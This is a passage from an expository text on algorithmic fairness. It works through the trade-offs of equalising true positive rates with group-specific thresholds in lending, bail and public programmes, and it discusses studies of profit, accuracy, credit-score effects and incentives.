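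Better predictive values are not sufficient either. In the lender's original table, at a common threshold of 0.8, the PPVs are equal and L's NPV is 67.7%, just below H's 68.0%. If the number of L members scoring 0.8 rose from 100 to 110, with 350 at 0.5 and 540 at 0.2, L's base rate would still be 37.1% and the scores would still be calibrated. L's NPV would then be 68.2%, which meets the theorem's condition on predictive values, but its TPR would be 23.7%, a third of H's.

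Predictive values also depend on the base rate, so they don't purely measure how well the institution tells applicants apart. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that a group's PPV may be low because it faces a lower threshold or merely because it has a lower base rate. For L to match H's PPV, the lender has to be better at separating good borrowers from bad ones in L than in H. In the row of the table with equal PPVs, a qualified member of L is 6.8 times as likely to get a loan as an unqualified one, compared with 3.1 times in H. So avoiding over-representation requires more than equally good predictions, at least if we measure their quality by error rates.

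The base rate affects the NPV in the opposite direction. Since fewer members of L are qualified, a rejection in L is more likely to be correct even if the lender chooses at random. After the lender lowers L's threshold to 0.5, L's NPV is 80% and H's is 68%, although the lender has learned nothing about anyone. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) notes that equal TPRs are compatible with equal NPVs if the error rates among the unqualified differ. In the lender's case, equal NPVs would require an FPR of 64.2% in L, close to its TPR of 71.4%, so the lender would barely distinguish good borrowers from bad ones. The PPV is therefore the more informative half of the condition.

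The comparison is also relative, so the lender can satisfy it by making worse decisions about H. If the lender kept L's threshold at 0.5 and made another 209 loans in H, all to people who will default, H's PPV would fall to 56.4%. The TPRs would stay equal and L would no longer be over-represented. Reich explicitly rejects deliberately making predictions for H less accurate.

Worse information about L can even equalise the TPRs, if the institution is lenient enough. Corbett-Davies and colleagues showed this with the Broward County data. A qualified defendant here is one who would not be rearrested for a violent offence, and selection means release before trial. About 79% of Black defendants and 88% of white defendants are qualified. The researchers supposed that a court detains anyone with at least a 25% risk of a violent offence, so that Black defendants who would not reoffend are detained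 more often than white ones. They then averaged together the scores of low-risk and high-risk Black defendants, in larger and larger groups, until the rates of wrongful detention were equal. By then the score was nearly useless for Black defendants, ranking a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender 57% of the time, down from 76%.

The averaging worked because the mean risk among Black defendants, 21%, is below the detention threshold, so more of them were released. Those still detained were not the riskiest, and the researchers call them "simply unlucky". At least 88% of released white defendants would not reoffend, while the figure for released Black defendants is only a little above their base rate of 79%. The theorem therefore implies that Black defendants are over-represented among those released, relative to their share of the people who would not reoffend.

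### Equal opportunity through better predictions

The lender can avoid over-representing L if it learns enough to identify L's good borrowers. Suppose new data lead it to score 331 members of L at 0.8 and the other 669 at about 0.16, leaving L's base rate unchanged. Around 265 of the 331 will repay. At the original common threshold, L's TPR is 71.4%, its PPV is 80% and its share of the loans is 39.8%. L's NPV rises to 84%, so L meets the theorem's condition on predictive values with the same threshold for everyone.

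Under this policy, the lender makes 139 fewer loans in L than it would if it lowered L's threshold to 0.5, and all 139 would have gone bad. L's qualified members get loans at the same rate under either policy, but its unqualified members get them 10.5% of the time instead of 32.6%. *Fairness Metrics* advises practitioners to treat a large difference in FPRs between groups as a drawback of having equal TPRs and equal PPVs together. Equal opportunity doesn't limit that difference, but someone who thinks unqualified applicants should also have equal chances would object that H's unqualified applicants get loans more than twice as often as L's.

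The required difference grows quickly with the gap in base rates. With base rates of 10% and 90%, L's odds of being qualified are 1/81 of H's, so if the TPRs were equal and L were not over-represented, L's FPR could be at most 1/81 of H's. To predict that well for L, an institution would have to be nearly certain about whom to reject. When base rates are far apart, better data may therefore reduce the over-representation that equal opportunity involves without eliminating it.

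Better predictions for a group can also lead to its over-representation. In the earlier case, better data give 400 members of L a score of 0.8 and raise L's TPR to 86.3%, well above H's. L then receives 400 of the 900 loans, or 44.4%. L is over-represented because the lender recognises more of its qualified members, and the two groups' PPVs are equal.

A rule requiring equal TPRs, though meant to protect the disadvantaged group, would now reduce lending to group L. Liu and colleagues proved that this happens whenever a profit-maximising lender selects a smaller share of the disadvantaged group but a larger share of its qualified members. Both conditions hold here, with selection rates of 40% in L and 50% in H. They attribute such cases to high inequality within the disadvantaged group, whose members are mostly either very good or very bad risks. To equalise the TPRs, the lender could make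 166 more loans in H to applicants with a score of 0.5, or refuse 69 applicants in L with a score of 0.8. At the lender's break-even probability of two-thirds, refusing the 69 would cost it less. L would then get 331 loans instead of 400, and its share of the loans would equal its share of the qualified, but 55 of the people refused would have repaid.

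## Group-specific thresholds and their cost in accuracy and profit

Many pairs of thresholds equalise the TPRs. The lender could raise H's threshold until H's TPR fell to L's 21.6%, turning away most of H's good borrowers, or it could lend to everybody. A lender that has to equalise the TPRs will want the pair that costs it least. Hardt and colleagues showed how to find that pair from past applicants' scores, groups and outcomes, without retraining the model that produces the scores.

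### Searching for the cheapest pair

The method uses a *receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve* for each group, which shows the FPR on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical axis at every possible threshold. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the threshold is so high that nobody gets a loan. It climbs to the top right as the threshold falls and the lender accepts more good borrowers and more bad ones. Groups with the same TPR are at the same height on their curves, so the lender can choose one height and read each group's threshold and FPR from its curve.

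To compare heights, the lender needs to know how much each loan earns or loses, so suppose from here on that a repaid loan earns 2 units and a default loses 3. The break-even probability is then 3/5, a little below the two-thirds used in earlier sections, and the lender still wants to accept a score of 0.8 and refuse a score of 0.5. At a common threshold it makes 480 good loans and 120 bad ones, and earns 960 − 360 = 600 units. The table shows the most it can earn at four heights. Where a height falls between two thresholds, the lender draws lots among applicants with the same score.

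| TPR in both groups | Payoff from H | Payoff from L | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21.6% | 151 | 100 | 251 |
| 60.0% | 420 | −43 | 377 |
| 71.4% | 500 | −85 | 415 |
| 89.3% | 400 | −748 | −348 |

The total rises to a single peak and then falls. Hardt and colleagues show that this holds in general, because the cost of the best rule is a convex function of the TPR. A *ternary search* can therefore find the peak. It compares the totals at two TPRs inside the range, discards the part of the range beyond the worse one, and repeats.

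The peak is at 71.4%, where the lender leaves H's threshold at 0.8 and lowers L's to 0.5, as in the previous section. The lender's payoff falls by 31%, from 600 to 415. Lending to L earned 100 units at the common threshold and now loses 85.

If the scores are finely graded, equal opportunity needs only one fixed threshold per group. Equalised odds is harder because both groups must have the same TPR and the same FPR, and their ROC curves may meet only at the two ends. The lender then has to use a point below at least one of the curves. It can do this by setting two thresholds for a group, accepting everyone above the higher one, refusing everyone below the lower one and accepting those in between with a fixed probability. The group whose members are hardest to predict therefore limits how well the lender can select applicants from either group.

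Hardt and colleagues prove that adjusting thresholds after training loses nothing compared with building the fairness requirement into the model if the score is already the best prediction the data allow, and loses little if the score is close to the best. The loss compared with an unconstrained lender can still be large, and they recommend investing in better data first.

*Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) searches over false positive and true positive rates instead of thresholds. The method first finds every pair of rates that a rule based on the score can achieve for each group, including rules that use a lottery, and then limits its search to those pairs.

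### How far each threshold moves

A short derivation shows how the two best thresholds are related. Let c be the break-even probability, and measure money in units of the gain on a good loan plus the loss on a bad one, which is 2 + 3 = 5 here. A loan to someone with a score of s then has an expected payoff of

s(1 − c) − (1 − s)c = s − c.

Write π_L for L's qualified members as a share of *all* applicants, which is 371/2,000 or 0.1855, and π_H for H's, which is 0.28. A loan at score s adds s expected good loans to its group, so it raises the group's TPR in proportion to s/π. Now suppose that someone pays the lender λ for each unit by which L's TPR rises and charges it λ for each unit by which H's TPR rises, with all amounts averaged over the applicants. A loan in L is worth making if s − c + λs/π_L is at least zero, and a loan in H if s − c − λs/π_H is at least zero. Rearranging gives the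 thresholds:

- for L, c/(1 + λ/π_L)
- for H, c/(1 − λ/π_H).

When λ is zero, both thresholds equal c. As λ rises, L's threshold falls and H's rises until the TPRs are equal. The λ at that point is the payoff the lender gives up at the margin to close the gap.

In the lender's case, any λ from 0.037 to 0.07 produces equal TPRs because the scores are coarse. At 0.05, the thresholds are 0.47 for L and 0.73 for H. H's threshold was 0.6 before, but nobody in H scores between 0.6 and 0.73, so no one in H loses a loan. In the lender's units, the lower end of the λ range is 3.71 per percentage point. Multiplying that by the original TPR gap of 49.9 points gives the loss of 185.

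The price λ drops out if we combine the two formulas:

π_L/t_L + π_H/t_H = (π_L + π_H)/c,

where t_L and t_H are the two thresholds. The break-even probability is therefore an average of the thresholds (a harmonic mean), weighted by each group's number of qualified members. If L is small, its threshold moves a long way while H's hardly moves. If the groups are of similar size, both can move a lot.

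Reich's model with normally distributed scores illustrates the second case. In the previous section's example, the groups were equally large, H's threshold stayed at an 84% chance of repaying, and L's was lowered to 63%, which made both TPRs 29.2%. If 84% is the break-even probability, this policy keeps about 43% of the lender's maximum profit, by direct integration. The most profitable pair of thresholds that equalizes the TPRs is roughly 90% for H and 73% for L, and it keeps about 74%. Both TPRs are then about 18%, so the lender saves money by refusing more than a third of the qualified members of H who would have received loans at the 84% threshold.

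### Accuracy and payoff can move differently

Lowering L's threshold cuts the lender's payoff by 31% but doesn't change its accuracy. At the common threshold, the lender makes the right decision for 1,429 of the 2,000 applicants, lending to 480 who will repay and refusing 949 who won't. After it lowers L's threshold, it lends to 665 who will repay and refuses 764 who won't, which is again 1,429 right decisions. The total stays the same because the 370 extra borrowers each have a 50% chance of repaying, so lending to them is correct as often as refusing them.

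| Measure | Common threshold of 0.8 | L's threshold lowered to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 600 | 415 |
| Accuracy | 71.45% | 71.45% |
| PPV, both groups together | 80.0% | 68.6% |
| Balanced accuracy in L | 59.2% | 69.4% |

Refusing a good borrower and approving one who defaults lower accuracy equally, so the break-even probability for accuracy is 0.5. Lowering a threshold below 0.5 therefore reduces accuracy as well. In the simulation by Darapaneni and colleagues, lowering the second group's threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 raised its TPR to 73.4%, close to the other group's 71.8%. Overall accuracy fell only from 75.1% to 72.9%, but the second group's PPV fell from 68.5% to 53.9%, so a lender with a break-even probability of 0.6 would now lose money on that group.

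*Balanced accuracy*, in the last row of the table, is the average of the TPR and the share of unqualified applicants the lender refuses. On this measure, the lender's decisions about L improve by ten points. A lender can get high plain accuracy on a mostly unqualified group by refusing most of its members, and balanced accuracy removes that advantage. The two measures can differ widely in practice. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) reports that one threshold-adjusting method lowered accuracy for the worst-served group by 13.3 percentage points on average, but lowered balanced accuracy by only 3.2 points.

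An institution's accounts may leave out some of its mistakes. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) distinguishes an accuracy cost, which includes both mistaken acceptances and mistaken rejections, from a "selective" cost, which includes nothing for people who are rejected. The selective cost suits lending and hiring, where nobody observes how rejected applicants would have turned out. The lender's payoff is selective because it does not count the 291 good borrowers refused in L at the common threshold.

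Payoff also depends on how thin the lender's margin is. In the example it equals

number of loans × 5 × (PPV − 0.6).

At a PPV of 80%, which is 20 points above break-even, losing one point of PPV on the same number of loans reduces the payoff by 5%. At 62%, only 2 points above break-even, the same loss would cut the payoff in half. A small change in PPV reported in a study may therefore mean a large change in profit.

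### Evidence from consumer credit

Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, for people classed as Asian, white, Hispanic or Black. A person counted as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. The researchers assumed that a lender breaks even on a borrower with an 82% chance of repaying, which means a bad loan costs about four and a half times what a good one earns. They then calculated the best thresholds under five rules.

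| Rule | Requirement | Share of maximum profit kept |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | None; each group's threshold is the score at which 82% repay | 100% |
| Race-blind | The same score threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Equal TPRs | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | Equal TPRs and equal FPRs | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | Equal selection rates | 69.8% |

The race-blind rule lost 0.7% of the maximum profit because the default rate at a given score differed slightly between groups. Under this rule, Black people who would not default were also much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who would not default. Equal opportunity, which closes that gap, cost 7.2% of the maximum profit, less than a quarter of the cost of demographic parity. Equalised odds cost more than twice as much as equal opportunity because the lender could no longer use its better predictions for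 white borrowers.

These figures are better for comparing the rules than for predicting a bank's profits. They are based on default on any account, and someone with an 18% chance of that has only about a 2% chance of defaulting on a given new loan. Hardt and colleagues used this measure because it made the difference between equal opportunity and equalised odds easier to see.

Meursault and colleagues found a much smaller cost when they compared neighbourhoods. Their 2022 working paper used credit-bureau records from 2000 to 2021 for a national sample of people with a credit file. Group L consisted of people in census tracts with a median income below 80% of the median for the surrounding metropolitan area. Among people who were up to date with their payments, L made up about 18%, and 86% of L avoided default over the next two years, compared with 92% of the others. The researchers trained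 two models on one period and tested them on a later one, repeating this eight times. The models were logistic regression, the traditional tool of credit scoring, and XGBoost, which builds a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it.

They assumed that the profit from four good loans covers the loss from one default, which puts the break-even probability at 80%. In the training data for the last period, the most profitable common threshold gave TPRs of 85% in lower-income neighbourhoods and 91% in the others. They then lowered the threshold for the lower-income neighbourhoods until the TPRs matched, and left the other threshold unchanged so that nobody would lose a loan. Moving both would have been only slightly more profitable, because the lower-income neighbourhoods had only about a sixth of the qualified people and so, by the weighted average above, the other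 threshold would barely have moved.

With XGBoost, equalizing TPRs reduced the profit measure by about 0.6% in later data. Across all test periods, the share of the lower-income group who got loans and repaid them rose from 58.6% to 68.2%, and the share who got loans and defaulted rose from 2.3% to 4.1%.

These last figures are hard to reconcile with a loss. If one default cancels the profit from four good loans, 9.6 more good loans and 1.8 more bad ones per 100 people should have raised profit slightly, since 9.6 − 4 × 1.8 = 2.4. The figures also imply a TPR of about 70% at the common threshold, well below 85%. The use of different periods may explain the discrepancy in TPR but not the one in profit, so the 0.6% is best treated as evidence that the cost was small rather than as a precise estimate.

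Switching from logistic regression to XGBoost raised profit by more than equalizing TPRs reduced it. On a scale where XGBoost with a common threshold earns 1,000, XGBoost with equal TPRs earned just under 995, and logistic regression with a common threshold just under 990. XGBoost approved fewer defaulters at every threshold and among all borrowers, whereas the lower threshold affected only the 18% in lower-income areas. In the 2025 journal version, Meursault and colleagues again conclude that the gains from machine learning outweigh the cost of separate thresholds.

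Whether this makes equal opportunity affordable depends on what the lender would otherwise do. A bank that adopts a better model and lower thresholds together earns more than it did before, but if it already has the better model, lowering the thresholds gives up part of the gain. The result therefore bears more on when to lower thresholds than on what lowering them costs. The ratio of four good loans to one default matters less, since the Philadelphia Fed's *Advancing Fairness in Lending Through Machine Learning* describes it as a simplification and reports that the findings hold with other numbers.

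The Philadelphia Fed's *In consumer credit markets can fairness and profits rise simultaneously* describes the goal as making the same decision for people who are similarly likely to repay, wherever they live. With a calibrated score, a common threshold already does that. Lowering L's threshold gives people who *will* repay the same chance of a loan in both areas, but people with the same probability of repaying then get different decisions depending on where they live.

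### Bail decisions and public programmes

Two further studies appear to disagree about the size of the trade-off. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, estimated that fairness requirements in bail decisions would noticeably increase violent crime. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, found almost no loss of accuracy from improving fairness in four public-policy settings.

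The bail study used records of 3,377 defendants in Broward County. Corbett-Davies and colleagues trained their own model to predict violent reoffending within two years and assumed that a court detains the riskiest 30%. They proved that the safest rule applies one risk threshold to everyone, and that the safest rule with equal false positive rates uses a separate threshold for each group. Among defendants who would not have committed a violent crime, the single threshold detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants. The researchers then imposed three requirements, one at a time, keeping the share detained at 30%.

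| What must be equal for Black and white defendants | Detainees whom the safest rule would release | Estimated increase in violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| The share detained | 17% | 9% |
| The share detained among those who would not commit a violent crime | 14% | 7% |
| The share detained among those with a similar number of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

Only the middle row is equal opportunity, because detaining the same share of qualified defendants in each group also means releasing the same share. The single threshold gave true positive rates of 68% for Black defendants and 86% for white defendants. The first row is demographic parity, and the third compares defendants with similar records, regardless of what they later do.

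Rodolfa and colleagues worked with governments that could not help everyone who needed it, so "qualified" in their study means having the need that the programme addresses. Johnson County, Kansas, could offer mental-health outreach to 500 people at risk of returning to jail. San Jose could inspect only some of its apartment buildings for serious violations each year. El Salvador wanted to find the 10,000 pupils in one region most likely to drop out. For a fourth case, the researchers used public data to simulate helping 1,000 school projects at risk of missing their funding goals.

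To equalise the TPRs, they ranked each group by score and calculated, for each position, the share of the group's qualified members ranked at or above it. They then merged the rankings in order of that share, lowest first, and selected from the top until the places ran out. This determined how many places each group would get. They applied those numbers to a later set of people to see whether the TPRs stayed equal.

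Without the adjustment, the gap in TPR between groups ranged from 50% in Kansas, where white people had the higher rate, to 250% in El Salvador, between pupils of normal age and those who were old for their grade. The adjustment removed most of this gap. The PPV changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four cases, and none of the changes was statistically significant. When the number of places is fixed, accuracy and the overall TPR rise and fall with the PPV.

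The team also tried picking the best model for each group separately. This did worse at equalising TPRs for Hispanic people in Kansas, who made up about 11% of the population. The researchers suspected that, with so few people to test on, they had chosen models that looked better than they were and therefore set aside too few places for the group.

### Why the estimates differ

Some of the disagreement comes from using different units. If about 79% of Black and 88% of white defendants in Broward County are qualified, as the previous section reported, then the detention rates imply that, of every 100 defendants, a single threshold releases about 6 who go on to commit a violent crime. A 7% increase adds roughly 0.4. The court detains 30 of every 100 defendants, so the share of detainees who would have committed a violent crime falls by about 1.5 percentage points. By the measure that Rodolfa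 and colleagues used, equal opportunity therefore lowers accuracy in bail only slightly more than it did in the worst of their four cases.

The value of a percentage point of PPV depends on the stakes. A misplaced inspection in San Jose wastes some of an inspector's time and leaves a dangerous building unchecked for longer. In the bail case, the same kind of mistake means detaining someone who would have done no harm and releasing someone who commits a violent crime. The same small change in PPV can therefore justify different conclusions in the two cases. Because the lender's margin is thin, a small change in PPV can also have a large effect on its profit.

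With a fixed number of places, equalising the true positive rates means taking places from people just above the threshold in one group and giving them to people just below it in the other. The first exchange causes almost no loss, since the two people have nearly the same score. Later exchanges cause more because the thresholds have moved apart, so the total loss grows roughly with the square of the distance between them. Closing half of a small gap causes about a quarter of the loss from closing all of it.

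Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that the thresholds had to move only a short distance because capacity was tight. When a programme selects very few people, the threshold is high and people with a real need are common on both sides of it, so a small shift moves enough of them across to equalise the TPRs. El Salvador had 10,000 places for about 300,000 pupils, or 3%. The court in the bail study detained 30%, so it reached much further down the ranking. If the hypothesis of Rodolfa and colleagues is right, thresholds there would have to move further. In Kansas, they varied the number of places and found almost no loss at any level they tried.

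The losses can still be large when places are limited. The earlier college with 600 places has to replace about 180 people from H, who score 0.8, with people from L who score 0.5, so each replacement loses 0.3 of a qualified student on average. The college's PPV drops from 80% to 71%, and at the lender's prices its payoff would fall from 600 to about 331, a larger drop than the lender's. The lender could add loans in L without giving up any profitable ones in H, but the college has to turn away someone from H for each person it adds from L, and nobody in L scores just below its original threshold.

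The gap in base rates matters most when the institution knows little else about people. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) proves that, with limited capacity, a version of equal opportunity can reduce the number of qualified people selected by a factor approaching the number of groups. Suppose two equally large groups, H and L, have base rates of 90% and 10%, and the institution can't tell members of the same group apart. If it fills every place from H, 90% of those selected are qualified. Equal TPRs require it to select the same share of each group, so only 50% are qualified. With base rates of 99% and 1%, equalizing TPRs reduces the number of qualified people selected by almost half. Better prediction reduces this loss because the institution can find L's qualified members without admitting many unqualified ones.

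Group-specific thresholds also reduce accuracy more when the data are less predictive for one group, according to Rodolfa and colleagues. That group's TPR at a high threshold tends to start lower, and admitting each further qualified person brings in more unqualified ones. None of their four cases seems to have had a severe form of this problem, which limits how far their result applies to lending, where Meursault and colleagues found that both models predicted default less well in lower-income areas.

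*On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* (2025) calls a population "ideal" if the best rule already satisfies equal opportunity at every break-even probability, so that requiring it never reduces accuracy or profit. In such a population, the qualified members of both groups must have the same distribution of scores. If the score is calibrated, and leaving aside applicants who are certain to be unqualified, this is possible only when the base rates are equal. Adding up 1/score over a group's qualified members gives the size of the group (in H, 400/0.8 + 100/0.5 + 60/0.2 = 1,000), so the average of 1/score among them is one divided by the base rate. When base rates differ, the TPRs can still coincide at one particular threshold by chance.

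### Rules that do not use group membership

Institutions may be unable to set a separate threshold for each group, sometimes because the law forbids it. Researchers have therefore designed methods that use group membership to train a model but not to assess applicants. The model learns to weigh the other data so that outcomes are more equal across groups. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, argue that these methods reduce accuracy more than separate thresholds do and can harm the people they are meant to help.

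Their simulated example has 2,000 job applicants, half of them women. The employer has always hired on years of work experience alone. Men average about 11 years and women about 5, so the employer hires far more men. The data also include hair length, which has nothing to do with the job but is longer on average among women. A model trained to equalise hiring rates without data on anyone's sex learns to favour long hair. It comes close to equal rates, but it rejects some short-haired women the employer would have hired and accepts some long-haired men it would have turned down.

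Separate thresholds avoid this because they preserve the order within each group, so a woman with more experience never loses out to a woman with less. An employer can also require that every woman who would have been hired at the common threshold is still hired. Lipton and colleagues prove that a rule with separate thresholds is at least as accurate as any other rule that selects the same share of each group. Filling a group's places with the people most likely to be qualified yields the largest number of qualified people, and any rule that also rewards hair length passes over some of them.

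Lipton and colleagues prove this for equal selection rates, but the argument also applies to equal TPRs. To reach a given TPR in a group, a lender makes the fewest bad loans by approving applicants in order of score, from the highest down.

Leaving group membership out of the decision rule may also change little except the rule's form. If the group can be inferred exactly from the other data, a flexible enough model can infer it and treat the groups just as separate thresholds would. If it can be inferred only partly, an institution under pressure to equalise outcomes has a reason to collect more data, such as hair length, that help predict a person's group but not whether they are qualified.

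## What lower thresholds do to the people selected and to incentives

When the lender lowers L's threshold from 0.8 to 0.5, it makes 370 more loans in L, and half of them end in default. The lender loses money on these defaults, and the borrowers may end up worse off than people who never got a loan. In several formal models, a lower threshold harms L under some conditions, even though the usual argument for lowering it is that L benefits.

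### Credit scores after a loan

Liu and colleagues judge a lending rule by how it changes borrowers' credit scores. In their simulation, repaying a loan adds 75 points, defaulting subtracts 150 and being refused changes nothing. A borrower who repays with probability s can expect a change of 75s − 150(1 − s) points, which is zero when s is two-thirds. In the lender's example, borrowers with a 0.8 chance of repaying would gain 30 points on average, those with a 0.5 chance would lose 37.5 and those with a 0.2 chance would lose 105.

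| Loans in L | Who gets them | Average change in credit score across L |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody | 0 |
| 100 | Everyone at 0.8 | +3.0 |
| 180 | Also 80 of the 370 people at 0.5 | 0 |
| 470 | Everyone at 0.5 or above | −10.9 |
| 1,000 | Everyone | −66.5 |

The *outcome curve* plots the last column against the group's selection rate. It rises as long as new borrowers have more than a two-thirds chance of repaying, then falls and crosses zero. Liu and colleagues call a positive average change "improvement", a zero change "stagnation" and a negative change "decline". L's curve peaks at a selection rate of 10%, the rate the common threshold produces, and crosses zero at 18%. Equal opportunity raises L's selection rate to 47%, far into decline.

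This outcome depends on the penalty for default. If a default lowered a borrower's credit score by 50 points instead of 150, applicants at 0.5 would gain 12.5 points on average, and lowering the threshold would raise L's average gain from 5.0 points to 9.6. It also depends on how risky the extra borrowers are. In the neighbourhoods that Meursault and colleagues studied, the lower threshold added 9.6 good loans and 1.8 bad ones per 100 people. If each good loan added 75 points and each bad one took away 150, those loans would raise the average credit score by 4.5 points.

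The model also assumes that a refusal does no harm, though Liu and colleagues note that one could add a penalty for it. In the example, if a refusal lowered an applicant's credit score by 37.5 points, people at 0.5 would do equally badly with or without the loan.

### When a parity rule over-lends

A bank usually needs a higher chance of repayment to break even than the borrower does, because a default costs it the sum it lent and a repaid loan earns it only the interest. Liu and colleagues build this into their model, so a bank in the model that only maximises profit never lowers a group's average credit score. A somewhat lower threshold can also help L. If the bank breaks even at 80% and the borrower at two-thirds, loans to people between those two points lose the bank money but raise credit scores on average. The lender in the example has no such range, since it breaks even at 60%.

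Equal opportunity makes the bank over-lend if the bank's preferred TPR for H is higher than the TPR at which L's outcome curve reaches zero, and L is a small enough share of the applicants. In the example, L's curve reaches zero at a TPR of 32%, compared with 71% in H. L's share matters because a bank that must equalise TPRs across two groups mostly adjusts the smaller group's. The same holds for demographic parity, with selection rates in place of TPRs.

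Neither equal opportunity nor demographic parity is always safer for L. Liu and colleagues find that equal opportunity is the more cautious rule when three conditions hold: the groups' scores have the same distribution except that L's is shifted downwards, the chance of repayment rises linearly with the score, and lending to everyone above L's average score would improve L's credit scores. Equal opportunity then helps L whenever demographic parity does, and for some group sizes it helps L even though demographic parity would harm it.

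The simulation uses the 2003 credit scores that Hardt and colleagues analysed, restricted to Black people (18% of the simulated population) and white people (82%). Liu and colleagues simulated two banks. One loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so it breaks even on borrowers with an 80% chance of repaying. The other loses ten times as much and breaks even at 91%. With the first bank, demographic parity lowered Black people's average credit score, while equal opportunity changed it about as much as profit maximisation did. With the stricter bank, neither demographic parity nor equal opportunity lowered it.

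These results probably overstate the danger. The data count a default on any account, which is much more common than a default on a particular new loan. The changes of 75 and 150 points are also assumptions rather than estimates. Liu and colleagues add that if a bank systematically underestimates L's scores, its ordinary threshold is already too strict for L, so a parity rule is more likely to help.

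### Rules that leave both groups worse off

In the models above, L gets more loans and may regret them, but a rule can also fail to produce the extra loans. Suppose L had 2,000 applicants instead of 1,000, with the same mix of scores. Lending to everyone in L at 0.5 would lose so much that the lender would rather equalise the TPRs by cutting loans in H from 500 to about 151. L would get no more loans than before, and the lender's payoff would fall from 700 to 351. With finely graded scores, L would gain at least a few loans, because the pair of thresholds that equalises the TPRs at the smallest loss to the lender always includes a lower one for L.

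Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, prove that both groups can lose when an institution trains a new model to meet the rule instead of moving thresholds on a fixed score. They measure a group's welfare by the share of its members who get the favourable decision. Their institution uses a *support vector machine*, which draws a flat boundary between the people it accepts and those it rejects. A fairness constraint limits how strongly group membership may be associated with distance from the boundary, and a smaller value of the parameter ε makes this limit stricter.

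Lowering ε slightly tilts the boundary and makes the model fit the data less well, but often no applicant's outcome changes. When outcomes do change, an applicant may go from accepted to rejected while no one goes the other way. Hu and Chen prove that an institution that always prefers the smaller ε will therefore sometimes choose decisions that are worse for one party and better for none. They found such cases among men and women in the Adult dataset, a standard set of American census records.

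The result depends on the flat boundary and on a constraint that only approximates equal treatment of the groups. Changing ε moves the boundary for everyone, so the people who cross it may not belong to the group the rule is meant to help. Separate thresholds on a calibrated score avoid this problem, because lowering the threshold for L can only add people from L. Hu and Chen also count every acceptance as a gain, whereas in Liu and colleagues' model, acceptance can leave borrowers worse off. Because parity rules can be harmful, *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) instead requires equal welfare across groups.

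In Fu, Aseri and colleagues' *"Un"Fair Machine Learning Algorithms*, both groups can lose because the firm spends less on prediction. The firm chooses how much effort to put into its algorithm. The same effort separates good applicants from bad ones less well in group L than in group H, and the firm would lose money if it accepted everyone in either group.

As a numerical example, let s be the firm's effort, between 0 and 0.5. In H, qualified applicants have scores spread evenly between s and 1, and unqualified applicants between 0 and 1 − s. In L, scores separate the two half as well, so s/2 replaces s. Suppose that accepting everyone in L would lose 1.2 times as much on the unqualified as it earned on the qualified, and that effort costs enough that the firm chooses s = 0.4 under a common threshold. Solving the paper's equations gives the following results.

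| Rule | Effort | TPR in L | TPR in H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common threshold | 0.40 | 50% | 67% |
| Equal opportunity, if effort stayed the same | 0.40 | 67% | 67% |
| Equal opportunity, with the effort the firm would choose | 0.27 | 38% | 38% |

If the firm's effort stays fixed, equal opportunity raises L's TPR by 17 points. But it also reduces what the firm earns from better prediction, because each improvement now requires the firm to accept more people from L, on whom it loses money. The firm therefore cuts its effort, predicts less accurately, and accepts fewer qualified people in both groups. L loses only when its applicants are risky enough. If the loss from accepting everyone in L were only 1.05 times the gain, for example, and the firm still chose an effort of 0.4 under a common threshold, it would cut its effort to 0.36 under equal opportunity and L's TPR would rise to 57%.

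Fu and colleagues support their assumption about L with data on 3,776 applications to the lending platform Prosper, where their best algorithm predicted repayment correctly for 73% of men and 65% of women. Accuracy depends partly on base rates, so this is only rough evidence that qualified and unqualified applicants are harder to tell apart in one group. The firm still put in less effort under equal opportunity in two extensions of the model, one where past approvals improve later predictions and one where L's share of qualified applicants rises to match H's.

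Two features of the model limit what it implies for the lender. Its scores are not calibrated, so a common threshold does not mean the same chance of repayment in both groups. At an effort of 0.4, everyone in H who scores above 0.6 is qualified, but in L a score between 0.6 and 0.8 gives no information about whether an applicant is qualified, and the firm loses money on these applicants even under a common threshold. The firm also cannot direct its effort at one group. If a lender could, equal opportunity would give it a reason to study L more closely, because identifying L's qualified applicants more accurately would make the rule cheaper to meet.

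### Whether lower standards discourage people from qualifying

So far, the number of qualified people in L has been fixed. *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) models workers who decide whether to acquire skills and employers who form beliefs about how many have done so. The following invented version of its argument uses three test results.

A job is worth 100 to any worker. Training costs each worker between 0 and 100, with every amount equally common. Trained workers get a clear pass 40% of the time and an unclear result 60% of the time. Untrained workers get a clear fail 70% of the time and an unclear result 30% of the time. The employer hires anyone who is at least 60% likely to be trained.

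If the employer believes that 70% of a group is trained, it puts the chance that a worker with an unclear result is trained at 82% and hires them. Trained workers then always get the job, and untrained workers get it 30% of the time. Training adds 70 percentage points to the chance of a job, so it is worth 70, and the 70% of workers who can train for less than that do so. If the employer believes that only 40% are trained, it puts the chance for an unclear result at 57% and turns those workers away. Training is then worth only 40, and 40% of workers train. In both cases, the share of workers who train matches the employer's belief, so two initially identical groups can end up with different base rates, H at 70% and L at 40%.

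Suppose the law requires equal hiring rates and L is a tenth of the workforce. The employer hires 79% of H and, before the law, 16% of L. Because L is small, the cheapest way to comply is to raise L's rate. Hiring everyone in L with a pass or an unclear result raises it only to 58%, so the employer must also hire half of those who clearly failed. An untrained member of L now has a 65% chance of a job, so training is worth only 35. Fewer members of L then train, and the employer has to hire more people who failed in order to meet the quota. This continues until only 30% of L are trained, fewer than before the law.

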